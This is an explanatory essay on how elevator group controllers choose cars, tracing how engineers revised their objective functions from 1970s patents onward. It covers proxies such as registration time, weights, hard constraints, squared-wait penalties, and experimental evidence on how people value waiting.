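# What elevator dispatching teaches about choosing and revising objectives

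## How elevators are dispatched and how service is measured

Tall buildings usually have several elevators side by side. When someone presses a call button, a computer called the *group controller* chooses which car to send, a task engineers call dispatching. To program it, they must define good service, which could mean short average waits, no very long waits, quick journeys, or a low electricity bill. They have revised that definition repeatedly since the 1970s, often because passengers or building owners disliked the results. People who set goals for more capable AI systems also have to write a goal down and notice when it is wrong, and elevator engineers have done both on a machine simple enough to follow in detail.

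### The dispatching problem

A *hall call* is a request made by pressing the up or down button on a landing. A *car call* is a request for a floor made from inside the elevator. In a conventional building, the hall call comes first. Nikovski and Brand (2004), in *Exact Calculation of Expected Waiting Times for Group Elevator Control*, explain that passengers arrive at random times on random floors, and that the controller must assign a car to each hall call without a record of their destinations, which they enter only after boarding. The controller also has no count of the people waiting.

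Unknown destinations matter more because riders share cars, and one passenger's destination changes the wait of everyone else assigned to the same car. A rider who boards at the third floor and gets out at the fourth barely delays the next pickup, while one bound for the nineteenth may delay it by a minute. Passengers who have not yet arrived will add stops at floors and times nobody can predict exactly.

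The number of possible plans also makes dispatching difficult. Four cars can share out five hall calls in 4⁵, or 1,024, ways (Peters, 2014, *Elevator Dispatching*). A group of eight cars serving 20 floors has 38 hall buttons, and if all of them are lit there are 8³⁸ ways, about 2 followed by 34 zeros. No controller can try them all, so designers use shortcuts. The crudest is to send the nearest car that can still stop in time. A better one is to estimate when each car would arrive, allowing for stops on the way, and send the one that would arrive first.

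Designers also have to decide how long the controller can keep changing which car will answer a call. In most Western systems, it reassigns waiting calls several times a second, and a lantern shows which car is coming only as that car slows for the floor. According to Siikonen (2024), in *Current and future trends in vertical transportation*, Japanese systems fix the assignment at once and signal it, and passengers like having time to walk to the right door. However, each fixed assignment limits how the controller can respond to new calls.

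### From starters to microprocessors

People originally dispatched elevators. *Elevator Traffic Jams*, a 1927 item in New Zealand's *Greymouth Evening Star* based on New York reporting, describes an office building on lower Broadway where a synchronising clock lit lamps inside the cars to show operators when to speed up or slow down, so that a car left the ground floor every thirty seconds. A "starter" watched dials and signalled special orders. In another tower, a dispatcher sat out of sight in front of a board of bulbs, with one column for each shaft.

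Engineers at the Otis Elevator Company completed one of the first automatic traffic control systems in early 1925, according to Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. One of them, David Larson, still wrote in a patent he filed in 1930, *Dispatching and scheduling system*, that "an experienced starter" could supervise a group of elevators by hand. Later controllers followed fixed rules wired into relays, the electrical switches used in old telephone exchanges. Barney describes four basic types in *The History of Lift Traffic Control*. Three assigned cars by position alone, and the fourth took some account of how long a call had been waiting. Programmable computers arrived in the 1970s and made it practical to compute an arrival time for every car. Siikonen reports that waiting times fell by more than half when software replaced the relay boards in New York skyscrapers.

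### Interval and handling capacity

The thirty seconds between departures on Broadway is an *interval*, the average time between one car leaving the main lobby and the next. Designers still use it, along with *handling capacity*, the number of passengers a group can carry in five minutes. Both follow from the *round-trip time*, which is how long one car takes to leave the lobby, deliver its passengers and come back. The formula in the current international standard for planning elevators, ISO 8100-32, is

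round-trip time = 2Ht + (S + 1)s + 2Mp

Here H is the highest floor the car reaches, t the time it takes to pass one floor at full speed, S the number of stops on the way up, s the time lost at each stop, M the number of passengers, and p the time one passenger takes to get in or out. The extra stop is at the lobby, and M is doubled because each passenger gets in and out.

Suppose a car carries 12 people up a building with 15 floors above the lobby. If each rider is equally likely to want any floor, some will share a destination, and the expected number of stops is 15 × (1 − (14/15)¹²), or a little over eight. Suppose also that the car passes a floor in 1.5 seconds, loses 9 seconds at each stop, and takes one second for each passenger to board and one for each to leave. With eight stops above the lobby, one at the lobby and a run to the top, the round trip takes 45 + 81 + 24 = 150 seconds.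 Five such cars, evenly spaced, give an interval of 150 / 5 = 30 seconds. That allows ten departures from the lobby in five minutes, which carry 120 people at 12 per trip. The standard for an office building with several tenants is to carry more than 12% of the population in five minutes, so this group would suit a building of just under 1,000 people.

All of this can be worked out by hand from some facts about the machinery. *Beyond the Up Peak*, a paper from the consultancy Peters Research, explains that the calculation's inventors intended it to be done by hand and simplified it by assuming that everyone arrives at the lowest floor and travels up, roughly as in a morning rush. The formula for the probable number of stops dates from 1923. Waiting time is harder to calculate because it depends on when each passenger arrives, which car comes and whether there is room in it. Finding it required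 observers on the landings or a simulation that follows every passenger. Simulations date from the early 1970s, and most elevator companies and consultants had no general-purpose software for them until the late 1990s, according to Peters in *The Application of Simulation to Traffic Design and Dispatcher Testing*. Designers could therefore calculate how often cars left the lobby decades before they could calculate how long passengers waited.

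How much does that matter? In a perfectly regular system with room for everyone, very little. Passengers who just miss a car wait one full interval, those who just catch it wait no time at all, and the average is half the interval. But Peters simulated a group of five cars in the morning rush and raised the demand slightly past what the group could carry:

| Share of population arriving in five minutes | Interval | Average wait |
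|---|---|---|
| 14% | 33.3 s | 20.6 s |
| 15% | 33.8 s | 38.9 s |
| 16% | 34.3 s | 85.8 s |

The interval rose by one second and the average wait quadrupled. The cars were leaving full at the same regular rate as before, while the queue behind them grew. A designer who looked only at the interval would have missed the longer waits. Just below that breaking point, the average wait is a fairly steady 60% or so of the interval, so a 30-second interval corresponds to a wait of about 18 seconds.

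### Waiting time, journey time and long waits

*Waiting time* runs from a passenger's call or arrival on the landing until an elevator comes, but definitions differ on exactly when it starts and ends. Nikovski and Brand count from the passenger's arrival until boarding, whereas in ISO 8100-32 it runs from the registration of the call until the doors begin to open. The difference is small for one person, but it is worth checking which definition each manufacturer used when two quote averages a few seconds apart. *Transit time* is the time spent in the car, including stops for other people, and *journey time* is waiting time plus transit time.

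Designers usually target the average wait. The ISO standard sets the target below 30 seconds in the morning rush and below 40 at lunchtime. An average can hide a few very long waits, so designers also look at the share of passengers who wait longer than some limit, usually 60 seconds. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto list this share as a possible goal for a controller, along with average wait, average journey time and the sum of squared waits, which counts long waits more heavily.

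The choice among these measures can change which controller looks better. Crites and Barto simulated a ten-storey building with four cars during the afternoon rush to the lobby. The established methods they tested included one that divides the building into sectors, much as many real systems do, and one that tries to equalise the cars' loads. Load balancing had a shorter average wait than the sector method (19.4 seconds against 21.4) but a longer average journey (53.2 seconds against 47.7), and more of its passengers waited over a minute (2.74% against 1.12%). These results cover one simulated building and one kind of traffic, and the order might well differ elsewhere. An engineer choosing between the two methods would first have to decide which measures matter most.

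Better programming cannot remove the conflict either. Barney points out that the cars can carry only so many people. Once engineers have dealt with waste, such as slow doors or full cars that stop for new passengers, they can improve one measure only by worsening another, and a shorter wait for one passenger means a longer wait for someone else.

### What the controller can measure

Suppose the engineers settle on average waiting time. A conventional controller has no data on it. What it can time is how long each hall button stays lit, the *registration time* of the call. Peters and Smith (2008), in *Analysis of Elevator Performance and Passenger Demand with Destination Control*, make the same point about the devices that engineers attach to conventional elevators to check their service: these record calls, because the system has no information about passengers. (Systems in which passengers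 enter their floor before boarding can do better, provided that everyone registers.)

Registration time equals the wait of the first person to press the button, if the car has room, and excludes the waits of people who arrive later. Suppose three people reach a landing at 0, 20 and 30 seconds and a car arrives at 40. The registration time is 40 seconds, but the three people wait 40, 20 and 10 seconds, an average of about 23. On another floor, one person waits alone for 40 seconds. The controller records the same registration time for both calls, although the total wait is 70 seconds for the first and 40 for the second. If the car fills up and leaves somebody behind, that passenger presses the button again and the count restarts from zero.

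Hall-call logs distort passenger demand most when the building is busiest. In *Measuring and Simulating Elevator Passengers in Existing Buildings*, Peters and Evans compared a log of hall calls with a count by human observers in a building where they found 1,442 people. The observers recorded a clear morning peak of about 107 people using the elevators in five minutes. The peak did not appear in the log because a single press in the lobby could represent a whole carload, while a press upstairs often represented one person.

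Registration time is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that engineers optimize in place of what people care about. Engineers adopt it before anyone has argued about goals, because the button is the only thing wired to the computer. Optimizing it can also lead to plainly bad service. Peters (2014) describes a lobby in the morning rush where the one up call brings one car. While that car stands loading with its doors open, nobody can register another call. The system then has no unanswered calls, so empty cars may sit idle upstairs while several carloads of people queue in the lobby. The common remedy is to add artificial "parking calls" that bring idle cars down at times when engineers expect a rush.

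### Objective functions, weights and hard constraints

An *objective function* is the formula that a controller is designed to minimize or maximize. A simple controller may use the estimated number of seconds until a car reaches a call, and assign the call to the car with the lowest estimate. Most real formulas have more than one term, and a *weight* is the number that sets how much a term counts relative to the others.

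Peters (2014) gives an example with three cars and one hall call. Car A would arrive in 25 seconds, car B in 10 and car C in 5, but B already has to stop at that floor to let a rider out, so sending B would save the group a stop. Some controllers favor such a car by subtracting a bonus from its estimated arrival time. A 10-second bonus reduces B's estimate to zero, so B gets the call and the passenger waits 10 seconds instead of 5. With a 4-second bonus, C would still get the call. The bonus therefore sets how much longer the controller will make a passenger wait to save a stop. Peters considers it a good strategy in a busy building, where fewer stops mean more capacity, while accepting that some people will wait longer. In a related scheme that Barney describes, a percentage penalty for each extra stop improved performance up to a value of about 10%, but higher penalties made the assignments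 worse.

A *hard constraint* is a rule the controller may never break, even to improve its result on the objective function. Two such rules are nearly universal: a car may not pass a floor where a rider wants to get off, and it may not reverse before it has served the riders travelling in its present direction. Crites and Barto attribute both to "passenger expectations". The rules can lead to extra stops. A car going up could sometimes avoid a later stop by collecting a passenger who wants to go down, but that person would first have to ride the wrong way, which the industry generally considers unacceptable. Without the first rule, a controller that minimised only average waiting time might carry a rider past her floor to reach three people further up, because waiting time ends at boarding and her extra ride would not count.

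That would be a case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the stated objective and what its authors or users want. Barney gives another example, in which an engineer who wants to get the most from the equipment minimises the total time the cars spend travelling. The best way to do that is to run as few cars as possible and keep people in the lobby until there are enough to justify a trip, roughly as airlines do, but the waits would be intolerable. The formula is at fault in this example, whereas with the idle cars upstairs in the morning rush, the formula may be sensible and the trouble comes from the button data that engineers feed into it.

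Faults of either kind can be hard to find from the controller's own records, which contain only what its designers chose to measure. Designers normally develop dispatching programs in simulations where people do as they are told, but in real lobbies passengers press both buttons, hold doors open and board cars going the wrong way. Peters (2014) writes that it is not uncommon for consultants to hear from clients that "the statistics are good but the reality is different".

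## Otis from 1979 to 1995: penalising the longest wait

The Otis Elevator Company patented three successive versions of its dispatching objective between 1979 and 1995. Inventors have to explain in a patent what earlier methods lacked, so the patents show what Otis's engineers believed they were correcting each time. They are imperfect evidence, because inventors have a reason to make older methods look bad, and a patent does not prove that the company installed the method anywhere. Otis's engineers wrote the 1993 version in response to customers whose elevators had a good average wait but kept somebody waiting for more than two minutes once or twice in a thousand calls.

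### A score in seconds

Joseph Bittar filed the earliest version in December 1979. In *Relative system response elevator call assignments* (Bittar, 1982), he objected to the two methods then in use. Most group controllers divided the building into zones, about one for each car, and sent a car to any zone without one. Riders soon took the car out of its zone, and once it had started up it could not answer down calls. Some calls waited so long that a backup program had to send a car to them. A newer method assigned each call to the car expected to arrive first, but a crowd boarding along the way could make the estimate wrong, and then this method also needed a backup program. Bittar also complained that neither method accounted for the lobby's need for frequent service or for energy use, at a time of energy shortage.

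His replacement, *relative system response*, gives every car a score in seconds for every hall call, and the car with the lowest score gets the call. The score starts as an estimate of arrival time. The controller counts about one second for each floor the car passes at speed, 10 seconds for a stop to let a rider out, and 11 for a stop to collect someone, because a person on the landing has to find the car and walk to it. It then adds penalties and subtracts bonuses:

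| Condition of the car | Change to its score | Bittar's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its motor-generator is off | +20 | Starting it uses energy |
| It stands idle at the lobby and the call is elsewhere | +15 | The lobby should keep a car |
| It is full, but a rider will get out at the caller's floor | +14 | It may still have no room |
| It already has a lobby call and the new call is elsewhere | +12 | People accumulate in the lobby |
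| It stands idle at another floor | +8 | It can rest if a moving car takes the call |
| It has more than six car calls | +8 | The new rider will arrive late |
| It already holds this call | −10 | The call should not jump between cars |
| It must stop at the caller's floor anyway | −20 | One stop serves both purposes |

The motor-generator was the machine that supplied current to the hoist motor, and controllers shut it down when a car had nothing to do.

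Each number in the table sets how much of a passenger's time to trade for something else. Suppose a parked car with its generator off could reach a call in 5 seconds, and a running car with no bonuses or penalties could reach it in 22. The parked car scores at least 25 and the running car 22, so the running car gets the call. The passenger waits 17 seconds longer, and the building avoids starting a generator. Bittar applied the penalty even when the parked car stood at the caller's own floor. A running car that had to stop there anyway could be 40 seconds away and still get the call, with a score of 20.

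Bittar set each value at the delay he considered reasonable in return for the benefit. He wanted preferences that could be weighed against one another, whereas earlier controllers had used fixed commands. Under some older schemes, for example, a car already due to stop at the caller's floor got the call automatically, however far away it was. Only a few conditions were still close to hard constraints. A full car with nobody getting out at the caller's floor, or a car heading the wrong way, received a score of about 256 seconds, which in practice ruled it out.

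None of the bonuses or penalties depended on how long the caller had been waiting, so a car received the same score for a call two seconds old as for one two minutes old. The 12-second lobby penalty did protect people who were already waiting, by making the controller less likely to divert their car, but only those in the lobby.

### Changing the weights as a call ages

*Weighted relative system response elevator car assignment system*, a revision Bittar filed in 1988, kept the scoring method but let the bonuses and penalties vary. Bittar wrote that fixed bonuses and penalties had sometimes allowed waits to become large. In the revision, the controller divides the time each unanswered call has been waiting by the average wait for calls answered in the last five minutes. It raises the bonuses and penalties when the result is below 1 and lowers them when it is above 1.

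If the recent average is 20 seconds, Bittar's tables give these values for two of the numbers:

| Age of the call | Bonus for a car that must stop there anyway | Penalty for starting an idle car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 28 | 28 |
| 20 s | 20 | 20 |
| 60 s | 5 | 16 |
| Over 100 s | 0 | 12 |

The controller can wait for a car that can answer a new call efficiently, because the caller has not been waiting long. As the call ages, the score depends less on efficiency and more on arrival time alone, until the controller sends roughly whichever car can get there first.

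The average wait rises with traffic, however. When it reaches 60 seconds at a busy time, a caller who has waited 40 seconds is still below average, and the controller raises the bonuses and penalties on that call. Peters's case for saving stops in a busy building supports this. But 40 seconds is just as long for the passenger on a busy day as on a quiet one, and the comparison with the average doesn't reflect that. Bittar offered the numbers as examples that a simulator could refine, and he reported no test of them.

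Other Otis engineers worked on a different weakness, which was that a call does not show how many people are waiting. *Relative system response elevator dispatcher system using "artificial intelligence" to vary bonuses and penalties* (Thangavelu, 1993), a patent first filed in 1989, describes a controller that predicts the number of people waiting at each call from the traffic of the last few minutes and from the same time on similar days. The controller adjusts the bonuses and penalties to match. It can, for instance, penalise a heavily loaded car for stopping to collect only a few people.

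### Telling passengers which car will come

Both of Bittar's versions relied on the controller being able to keep reassigning waiting calls. If a deliveryman propped a door open to unload packages, the controller could give his car's calls to other cars. Bittar (1982) pointed out in a companion patent filed on the same day in 1979, *Dynamically reevaluated elevator call assignments*, that this works only if the landing doesn't show which car is coming until the last possible moment. Otherwise, a passenger who had already walked to a particular door would notice the change.

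Siikonen describes a Japanese practice called *instantaneous car assignment*, in which the controller makes a final choice of car and signals it immediately. This gives up most of that freedom. Otis's engineers treated it as a requirement of the Japanese market. A conventional lantern gives passengers only about two seconds' notice before the doors begin to open.

Bittar's scoring could suit both customs with a change to one number, the bonus for the car that already holds a call. A bonus of 10 seconds lets calls move freely but stops two cars with nearly equal scores from repeatedly trading the same call. Bittar warned that without a bonus, both cars might travel towards the same passenger, and one would arrive with nothing to do. At the maximum bonus, a call never changes cars. He thought that 30 or 40 seconds would probably keep the original car in most cases and still release a call when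 that car became unsuitable.

Fixing the assignment early makes the controller depend on a guess about where other passengers are going. Powell and Sirag (1994), in *Early car announcement*, give an example with six cars and 18 floors. A passenger on floor 12 presses the down button just as car 3 opens its doors there to pick up someone going up. That person has not yet entered a destination, so the controller estimates that car 3 can take the down call in 5 seconds, compared with 21 for car 5. The controller picks car 3, but the boarding passenger then presses the button for floor 18, so car 3 has to go up there before it can take the down call.

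After 32 seconds, car 3 is still going up and car 5 has passed floor 12 without stopping. After 67 seconds, the passenger is still waiting. Car 3 is coming down but still has to stop at floor 13, and any of three other cars would have arrived sooner. A controller that could reassign the call would have corrected the assignment within a second or two after the button was pressed inside car 3.

Powell and Williams had already proposed a remedy in *Elevator dispatching based on remaining response time* (1991). They noted that some buildings with instantaneous assignment had very long maximum registration times. They kept relative system response, but gave the call to the lowest-scoring car only if no other car could arrive at least 40 seconds sooner. This exception also applies to calls that the controller has already assigned, regardless of the original car's bonus for holding them.

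They simulated the rule for several real and hypothetical buildings. In three cases based on real buildings with instantaneous assignment, the longest registration time fell by between 26% and 40%. With conventional assignment it fell by about 10%. The difference fits their explanation, since a conventional controller can reassign calls freely and has already corrected many of its bad choices. The percentages measure only the longest registration time, which depends on a single call in each run, so they do not show how much the other passengers gained or lost.

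Powell and Sirag tried to solve this problem by delaying the announcement. Their controller keeps reassigning the call silently until one car's estimated arrival is earlier than every other car's by a calculated margin. The margin shrinks as the passenger waits and as the car approaches, and grows if the car might pick up many more stops on the way. In one example, the controller moves the call from car D to car C, then announces car C 10 seconds after the button press. They also expected the wait to seem shorter, because the announcement would split it into two roughly equal parts.

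### Rare long waits and the 1993 formula

*Elevator dispatching with multiple term objective function and instantaneous elevator assignment* (Powell and Williams, 1995), filed in August 1993, went further and replaced the objective. Powell and Williams reported that in heavy two-way traffic there was usually a call that waited a very long time, such as 135 seconds, though only one or two calls in a thousand did. Often several cars had passed the floor during the wait, because the controller had assigned the call to a different car. Customers had told Otis that these waits needed to be shorter.

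A rare long wait barely changes the average. If 999 calls take 20 seconds each and one takes 135, the average is 20.1 seconds. Cutting the long wait to 20 seconds would lower the average by about a tenth of a second, but if doing so made each of the other callers wait a quarter of a second longer, the average would rise. Powell and Williams wrote that giving an old call special treatment delays several others and might raise the average. They added that buyers in some markets would accept a higher average in return for a lower maximum.

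Their method gives each car the score

A·RRT + B·|PRT − 20| + δ·C·(maxPRT − 60)² + D·RSR

and assigns the call to the car with the lowest. The symbols have these meanings:

- RRT is the *remaining response time*, the estimated number of seconds before this car could reach the call, given the stops it already has to make.
- PRT is the *predicted registration time*, which adds the time the call has already waited to RRT. For a new call, the two are equal.
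- maxPRT is the longest predicted registration time among the calls already waiting, on the assumption that this car takes the new one.
- δ is a switch. It equals 1 if maxPRT is more than 60 seconds and 0 otherwise.
- RSR is the car's score under relative system response.
- A, B, C and D are weights.

The formula in the online text of the patent's description lacks the square, but Powell and Williams specify squaring in their explanation.

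The inventors added the third term to answer the customers. They regarded more than 90 seconds as a very long wait, and set the threshold at 60 because a call that had waited a minute was in danger of reaching 90. Squaring the time beyond 60 seconds makes the penalty grow quickly. If C is 1, a call that will take 65 seconds adds 25 to the score, one that will take 90 adds 900, and one that will take 135 adds 5,625. The inventors chose a square because they believed irritation rises faster and faster after the first minute, but they said another function would also do. Valk and Sirag later squared the whole wait in *Elevator dispatching with balanced passenger perception of waiting*.

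Powell and Williams give an example with two cars travelling down. Car B is at floor 11, on its way to a passenger at floor 6 who has already waited 50 seconds. Car C is at floor 14. Someone presses the down button at floor 9, which car B could reach in 6 seconds and car C in 15. If car B stops there, the passenger at floor 6 will wait 65 seconds in total. If car C takes the new call, the passenger at floor 6 will wait 55. Powell and Williams call the extra 10 seconds "the difference between an anxious passenger and a furious passenger".

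Set A and B to 1 and D to 0, and the scores are:

- Car B: 6 + |6 − 20| + C·(65 − 60)² = 20 + 25C
- Car C: 15 + |15 − 20| + 0 = 20

The C in the first score is the weight, not the car. Any positive weight sends car C, the farther one.

The choice is often harder than in this example. Sending car C makes the new passenger wait 9 seconds longer but saves the other passenger 10, so the total wait falls by one second. A controller that minimised the average wait of both passengers would have made the same choice. The older method goes wrong because it compares the cars mainly by how well they would serve the new call, and barely counts the delay to someone already waiting.

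The average and maximum waits conflict if car C is 25 seconds away. Its score is then 25 + 5 = 30, and the controller sends it only if the weight C is more than 0.4. Sending it still saves the passenger at floor 6 ten seconds, but the new passenger waits 19 seconds longer, so the total wait rises by 9 seconds. Whether that is better service depends on how much worse the sixty-fifth second of a wait is than the sixth, and the weight has to reflect that judgement.

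### Penalising a quick answer

The second term measures the distance from 20 seconds in either direction, so the controller penalises a car for arriving very early as well as very late. Powell and Williams explained that, in some markets, people believed a passenger would wait about 20 seconds without discomfort. A car that could reach someone in 5 seconds might therefore be more useful elsewhere.

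With A and B equal to 1, the first two terms add up to 20 for any new call that a car can reach within 20 seconds, because each second saved in the RRT term adds an equal penalty in the next. Cars B and C therefore tied in the example until the third term separated them. Among cars that can arrive within 20 seconds, the controller can choose the one that does least harm to the longest-waiting passenger, which is roughly what the inventors wanted.

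However, the result depends on the weights. If an owner set A to 1 and B to 2, a car 5 seconds away would score 5 + 30 = 35 and a car 20 seconds away would score 20. The controller would send the second car even if nobody else in the building was waiting. The reason to keep the nearer car free is that someone may need it more urgently, but the second term doesn't account for other calls. Penalising only the seconds beyond 20 would have reflected the same belief about comfort without rewarding the delay.

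The third term also has a gap, because it counts only the longest wait. Suppose a passenger on floor 3 will wait 100 seconds for car A, whichever car takes a new call upstairs. If car B takes the new call, another passenger's wait will rise from 70 seconds to 85. If car C takes it, that wait will stay at 70. The maximum is 100 in both cases, so the controller adds the same penalty to both cars and ignores the extra 15 seconds. A sum over every call above 60 seconds would have included them. This could happen more often when there are more long waits at once, and the customers' complaint arose in the busiest periods.

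Powell and Williams also let a call change cars at most once, and only if another car could arrive much sooner (for example, 40 seconds sooner) or the assigned car is moving away from the caller. The first assignment therefore has to be good, and they presented the formula partly as a way to improve it.

The evidence that it did so is thin. Powell and Williams reported no trial of the four-term formula, either in simulation or in a building. The reductions of 26% to 40% came from their earlier 40-second rule, which left Bittar's scoring in place. They did not say how many customers had complained, or whether anyone had asked those customers how large a rise in the average wait they would accept. The thresholds of 20 and 60 seconds were adjustable starting points based on the engineers' beliefs about passengers. The controller still used registration times rather than passengers' own waits.

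The building owner could choose the four weights. The RSR term was included so that an owner who preferred the older method could return to it by setting A, B and C to zero.

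## Squared waiting times: a formula for annoyance

The 1993 Otis formula squared only the seconds that a passenger waited beyond the first minute. Engineers at Mitsubishi Electric had proposed a steepening penalty for the whole wait in a 1977 patent application, which they later abandoned and replaced in 1979. In *Group supervisory system of elevator cars*, Umeda, Kamohara and colleagues criticised one of the most effective methods then known, in which the controller estimates the wait for every call and picks the car that gives the smallest total. Adding up seconds treats annoyance as proportional to time, so an increase from 70 seconds to 80 counts the same as one from zero to 10. The inventors held that each further second bothers people more than the last, so they proposed scoring a wait of t seconds as v = (t/10)² instead of v = t/10. This raises the score of a 20-second wait from 2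 to 4 and that of a 60-second wait from 6 to 36.

Their controller blends the two. When a new call comes in, it tries each car in turn and works out how much longer each caller would wait as a result. A caller whose predicted wait rises from t₀ to t₁ adds

(t₁ − t₀) + C(t₁² − t₀²)

to that car's score, and the car with the lowest score gets the call. The expression comes from giving each instant of a wait the weight 1 + 2Ct and integrating from t₀ to t₁. The inventors assumed a value of 0.05 for C, so a second at the start of a wait counts as 1 and a second added after a minute counts as 7.

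They worked through an example with three cars in a six-storey building, where a car takes 2 seconds to pass a floor and 8 seconds to stop. Someone on floor 5 presses the up button. A caller on floor 6 has already waited 10 seconds for car A, and one on floor 4 has waited 50 seconds for car B. The predicted waits, in seconds, depend on which car takes the new call:

| Car sent to floor 5 | Floor 5 | Floor 6 | Floor 4 | Total | Weighted score |
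|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 34 | 70 | 118 | 55.8 |
| B | 6 | 26 | 78 | 110 | 75.0 |
| C | 28 | 26 | 70 | 124 | 67.2 |

A controller that adds up unweighted waiting times sends car B, while one that uses the weighting sends car A. Either car's extra stop delays another caller by 8 seconds. Car A's stop raises the floor 6 caller's wait from 26 seconds to 34, which adds 32 to the weighted total, while car B's stop raises the floor 4 caller's wait from 70 seconds to 78, which adds 67.2. Compared with sending car B, sending car A adds 8 seconds to the total unweighted wait but shortens the longest wait by 8 seconds.

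If C were below about 0.015, the controller would send car B instead. Umeda and colleagues suggested that the weighting could also vary with the floor, the traffic and the time of day.

### What squaring does to the average

Suppose n people wait, with an average wait of m. Write each person's wait as m + d, where d is the difference from the average. Its square is m² + 2md + d². When the controller adds these up, the middle terms cancel because the differences sum to zero. The average of the d² terms is the *variance*, a measure of how unevenly the waits are spread, so

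sum of squared waits = n × (m² + variance)

A controller that minimises squared waits will therefore accept a higher average if the variance falls by enough. In the Mitsubishi example, sending car A instead of car B raises the average from 36.7 seconds to 39.3, which adds about 203 to m². The variance falls from 921 to 537, a drop of 384, so car A is also the better choice on plain squares.

Minimizing squared waiting times can make the average wait substantially longer. If waits average 30 seconds with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20, the average squared wait is 900 + 400 = 1,300, the same as if everyone waited about 36 seconds. The formula therefore favors making all waits equal even if the average rises by up to about six seconds.

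In some systems, the two goals don't conflict. *Risk-Averse Group Elevator Scheduling* (Brand and Nikovski, 2004) points out that if waits follow an exponential distribution, their average determines the whole distribution. The standard deviation equals the average, so the squared cost for n passengers with an average wait of m is 2nm², and a controller that lowers the average also lowers the squared cost and the share of long waits. *Statistical Analysis of Modern Elevator Dispatch Hall Car Response Times* (Halpern, 1995) reports that this distribution fitted relay-based dispatching fairly well but didn't fit the newer computer-based methods. Software could change the shape of the distribution, so engineers had to decide what shape they wanted.

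### Squaring twice

Valk and Sirag cited the Mitsubishi patent as an earlier attempt to match passengers' perception of waiting. In their own application, which they filed for Otis in June 2003, they added the ride and a second round of squaring. For each hall call and each car that could answer it, the controller follows these steps:

1. Predict the call's total wait, w, as in the 1993 formula.
2. Square w and multiply it by a constant, K₁, to get the perceived wait.
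3. Estimate the ride, T, as K₂ times the number of floors to the destination plus K₃ times the number of stops.
4. Square T and multiply it by K₄ to get the perceived travel time.
5. Add the two perceived times to get the perceived service time.
6. Square that sum.

The cost of one call is therefore

(K₁w² + K₄T²)²

The controller adds up this cost over all waiting calls for each possible set of assignments and chooses the set with the lowest total. The inventors left the constants open. When the destination is unknown, they suggested using past traffic or assuming that a caller going up will travel halfway to the top floor. Their description of step 3 counts the stops a car makes before it reaches the caller, which are part of the wait. The patent's claims instead cover travel time after the car answers the call, so the description may contain a drafting error.

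If the ride is short enough to ignore, the formula becomes K₁²w⁴. Doubling the wait multiplies the value by 16, and a 60-second wait gives a value 81 times as high as a 20-second one. If the wait were squared only once, the value would be nine times as high.

Valk and Sirag wanted to give quick rides to passengers who had waited a long time, and proposed adjusting the constants to do this. The outer square helps because its expansion contains the term 2K₁K₄w²T², which is largest when the same person has both a long wait and a long ride.

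They justified the outer square as a way to make perceived service times more equal. If calls A and B both have a perceived service time of 10, the squares add up to 200. If the times are 9 and 11, the squares add up to 202, so the controller chooses the equal pair. A plain sum would give 20 in both cases.

But these numbers already include the curve that is supposed to represent annoyance. If they are accurate, the two assignments cause the same total annoyance, and squaring the numbers again breaks the tie in favor of the more equal assignment. It can also override the total. Given a choice between 10 and 10 or 6 and 13, the controller picks the first pair because its squares add up to 200 rather than 205, even though the second pair causes less total annoyance, 19 against 20. An owner might think that fair, but it is a judgement about how to share annoyance among passengers, and no finding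 about how time feels could establish it.

The power also sets how much some passengers must give up to shorten another's wait. Suppose five people are waiting, the ride doesn't matter, and the controller can choose between two plans:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger's wait | 65 s | 55 s |
| Each of the other four waits | 10 s | 30 s |
| Average wait | 21 s | 35 s |
| Sum of squares | 4,625 | 6,625 |
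| Sum of fourth powers | 17.9 million | 12.4 million |
| Passengers waiting over 60 s | 1 | 0 |

Plan 1 has a lower average wait and a lower sum of squared waits. A controller that minimizes the sum of fourth powers chooses plan 2, which triples four people's waits to shorten the fifth person's by 10 seconds.

### Evidence for the curve

Valk and Sirag based their method on two claims they called discoveries. One was that time spent waiting for a car feels longer than time spent riding in it. The other was that passengers as a group find their service less offensive when the controller minimises the sum of squares, "or other exponential function", of perceived delay. They said that a function other than the square could be used for the wait and the ride. They reported no survey, experiment or simulation to support either claim. Umeda and colleagues also presented their curve as a fact about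 people without measuring anyone's reaction.

A psychological model that Osuna proposed in 1985 could produce a square. As *An extension of Osuna's model to observable queues* (Koçaş, 2015) summarises it, people accumulate stress while they wait idly, and the total stress measures how bad the wait is. If the intensity of the stress rises steadily from zero, the total grows with the square of the time, like the area of a triangle whose base and height both grow in proportion to the time. But the intensity may not rise steadily. *Impatience Over Time* suggests that people may even become less impatient when the end is in sight, as commuters might when their bus is about to arrive.

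Kagan, Hyndman and Davis (2026), in *Chasing Tails*, tested preferences about waits in online experiments with 1,114 paid participants, who had to sit through one of the waits they chose. In the first study, people wanted about 49 cents more to accept an average wait of 10 minutes instead of 5. They wanted about 12 cents more to accept an uncertain wait, with a standard deviation of one minute, instead of a certain one. This fits the idea that people dislike both long and unpredictable waits, but the amounts don't fit a formula that squares the wait. Going from 5 minutes to 10 adds 75 to the average squared wait, while the uncertainty adds only 1, so the second payment should have been less than a cent.

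Later studies fit the squared formula even less well. In one, most participants chose the wait with the higher variance when the average and two other measures of shape were the same. In another, 165 people compared waits with the same average, 9 minutes, and the same variance. By the identity above, the squared costs were equal, so someone who cared only about squared cost would have no preference. Between 76% and 84% preferred a small chance of a very long wait to a larger chance of a moderately long one. A fourth-power cost would usually predict the opposite preference, because it gives the most extreme waits the most weight. A measure based on the average of the worst outcomes, such as the slowest tenth, predicted the choices well.

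These results make it hard to defend squared waiting time as a general description of how people value waiting. They can't show how someone on a landing feels after 50 seconds, because the waits lasted minutes and people chose between them in advance, at a computer.

Engineers had practical reasons to square waiting times anyway. Umeda and colleagues designed their controller as a set of circuits, and could square a wait by feeding the same signal into both inputs of a multiplier. Hiller, Klug and Tuchscherer minimised a weighted sum of squared waiting and travel times to avoid long ones (*Improving the performance of elevator systems using exact reoptimization algorithms*, 2009). Crites and Barto also trained a controller on squared waits. Squaring can help avoid long waits whether or not it describes annoyance, and engineers can measure how well it does so in simulation.

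### Squaring an uncertain wait

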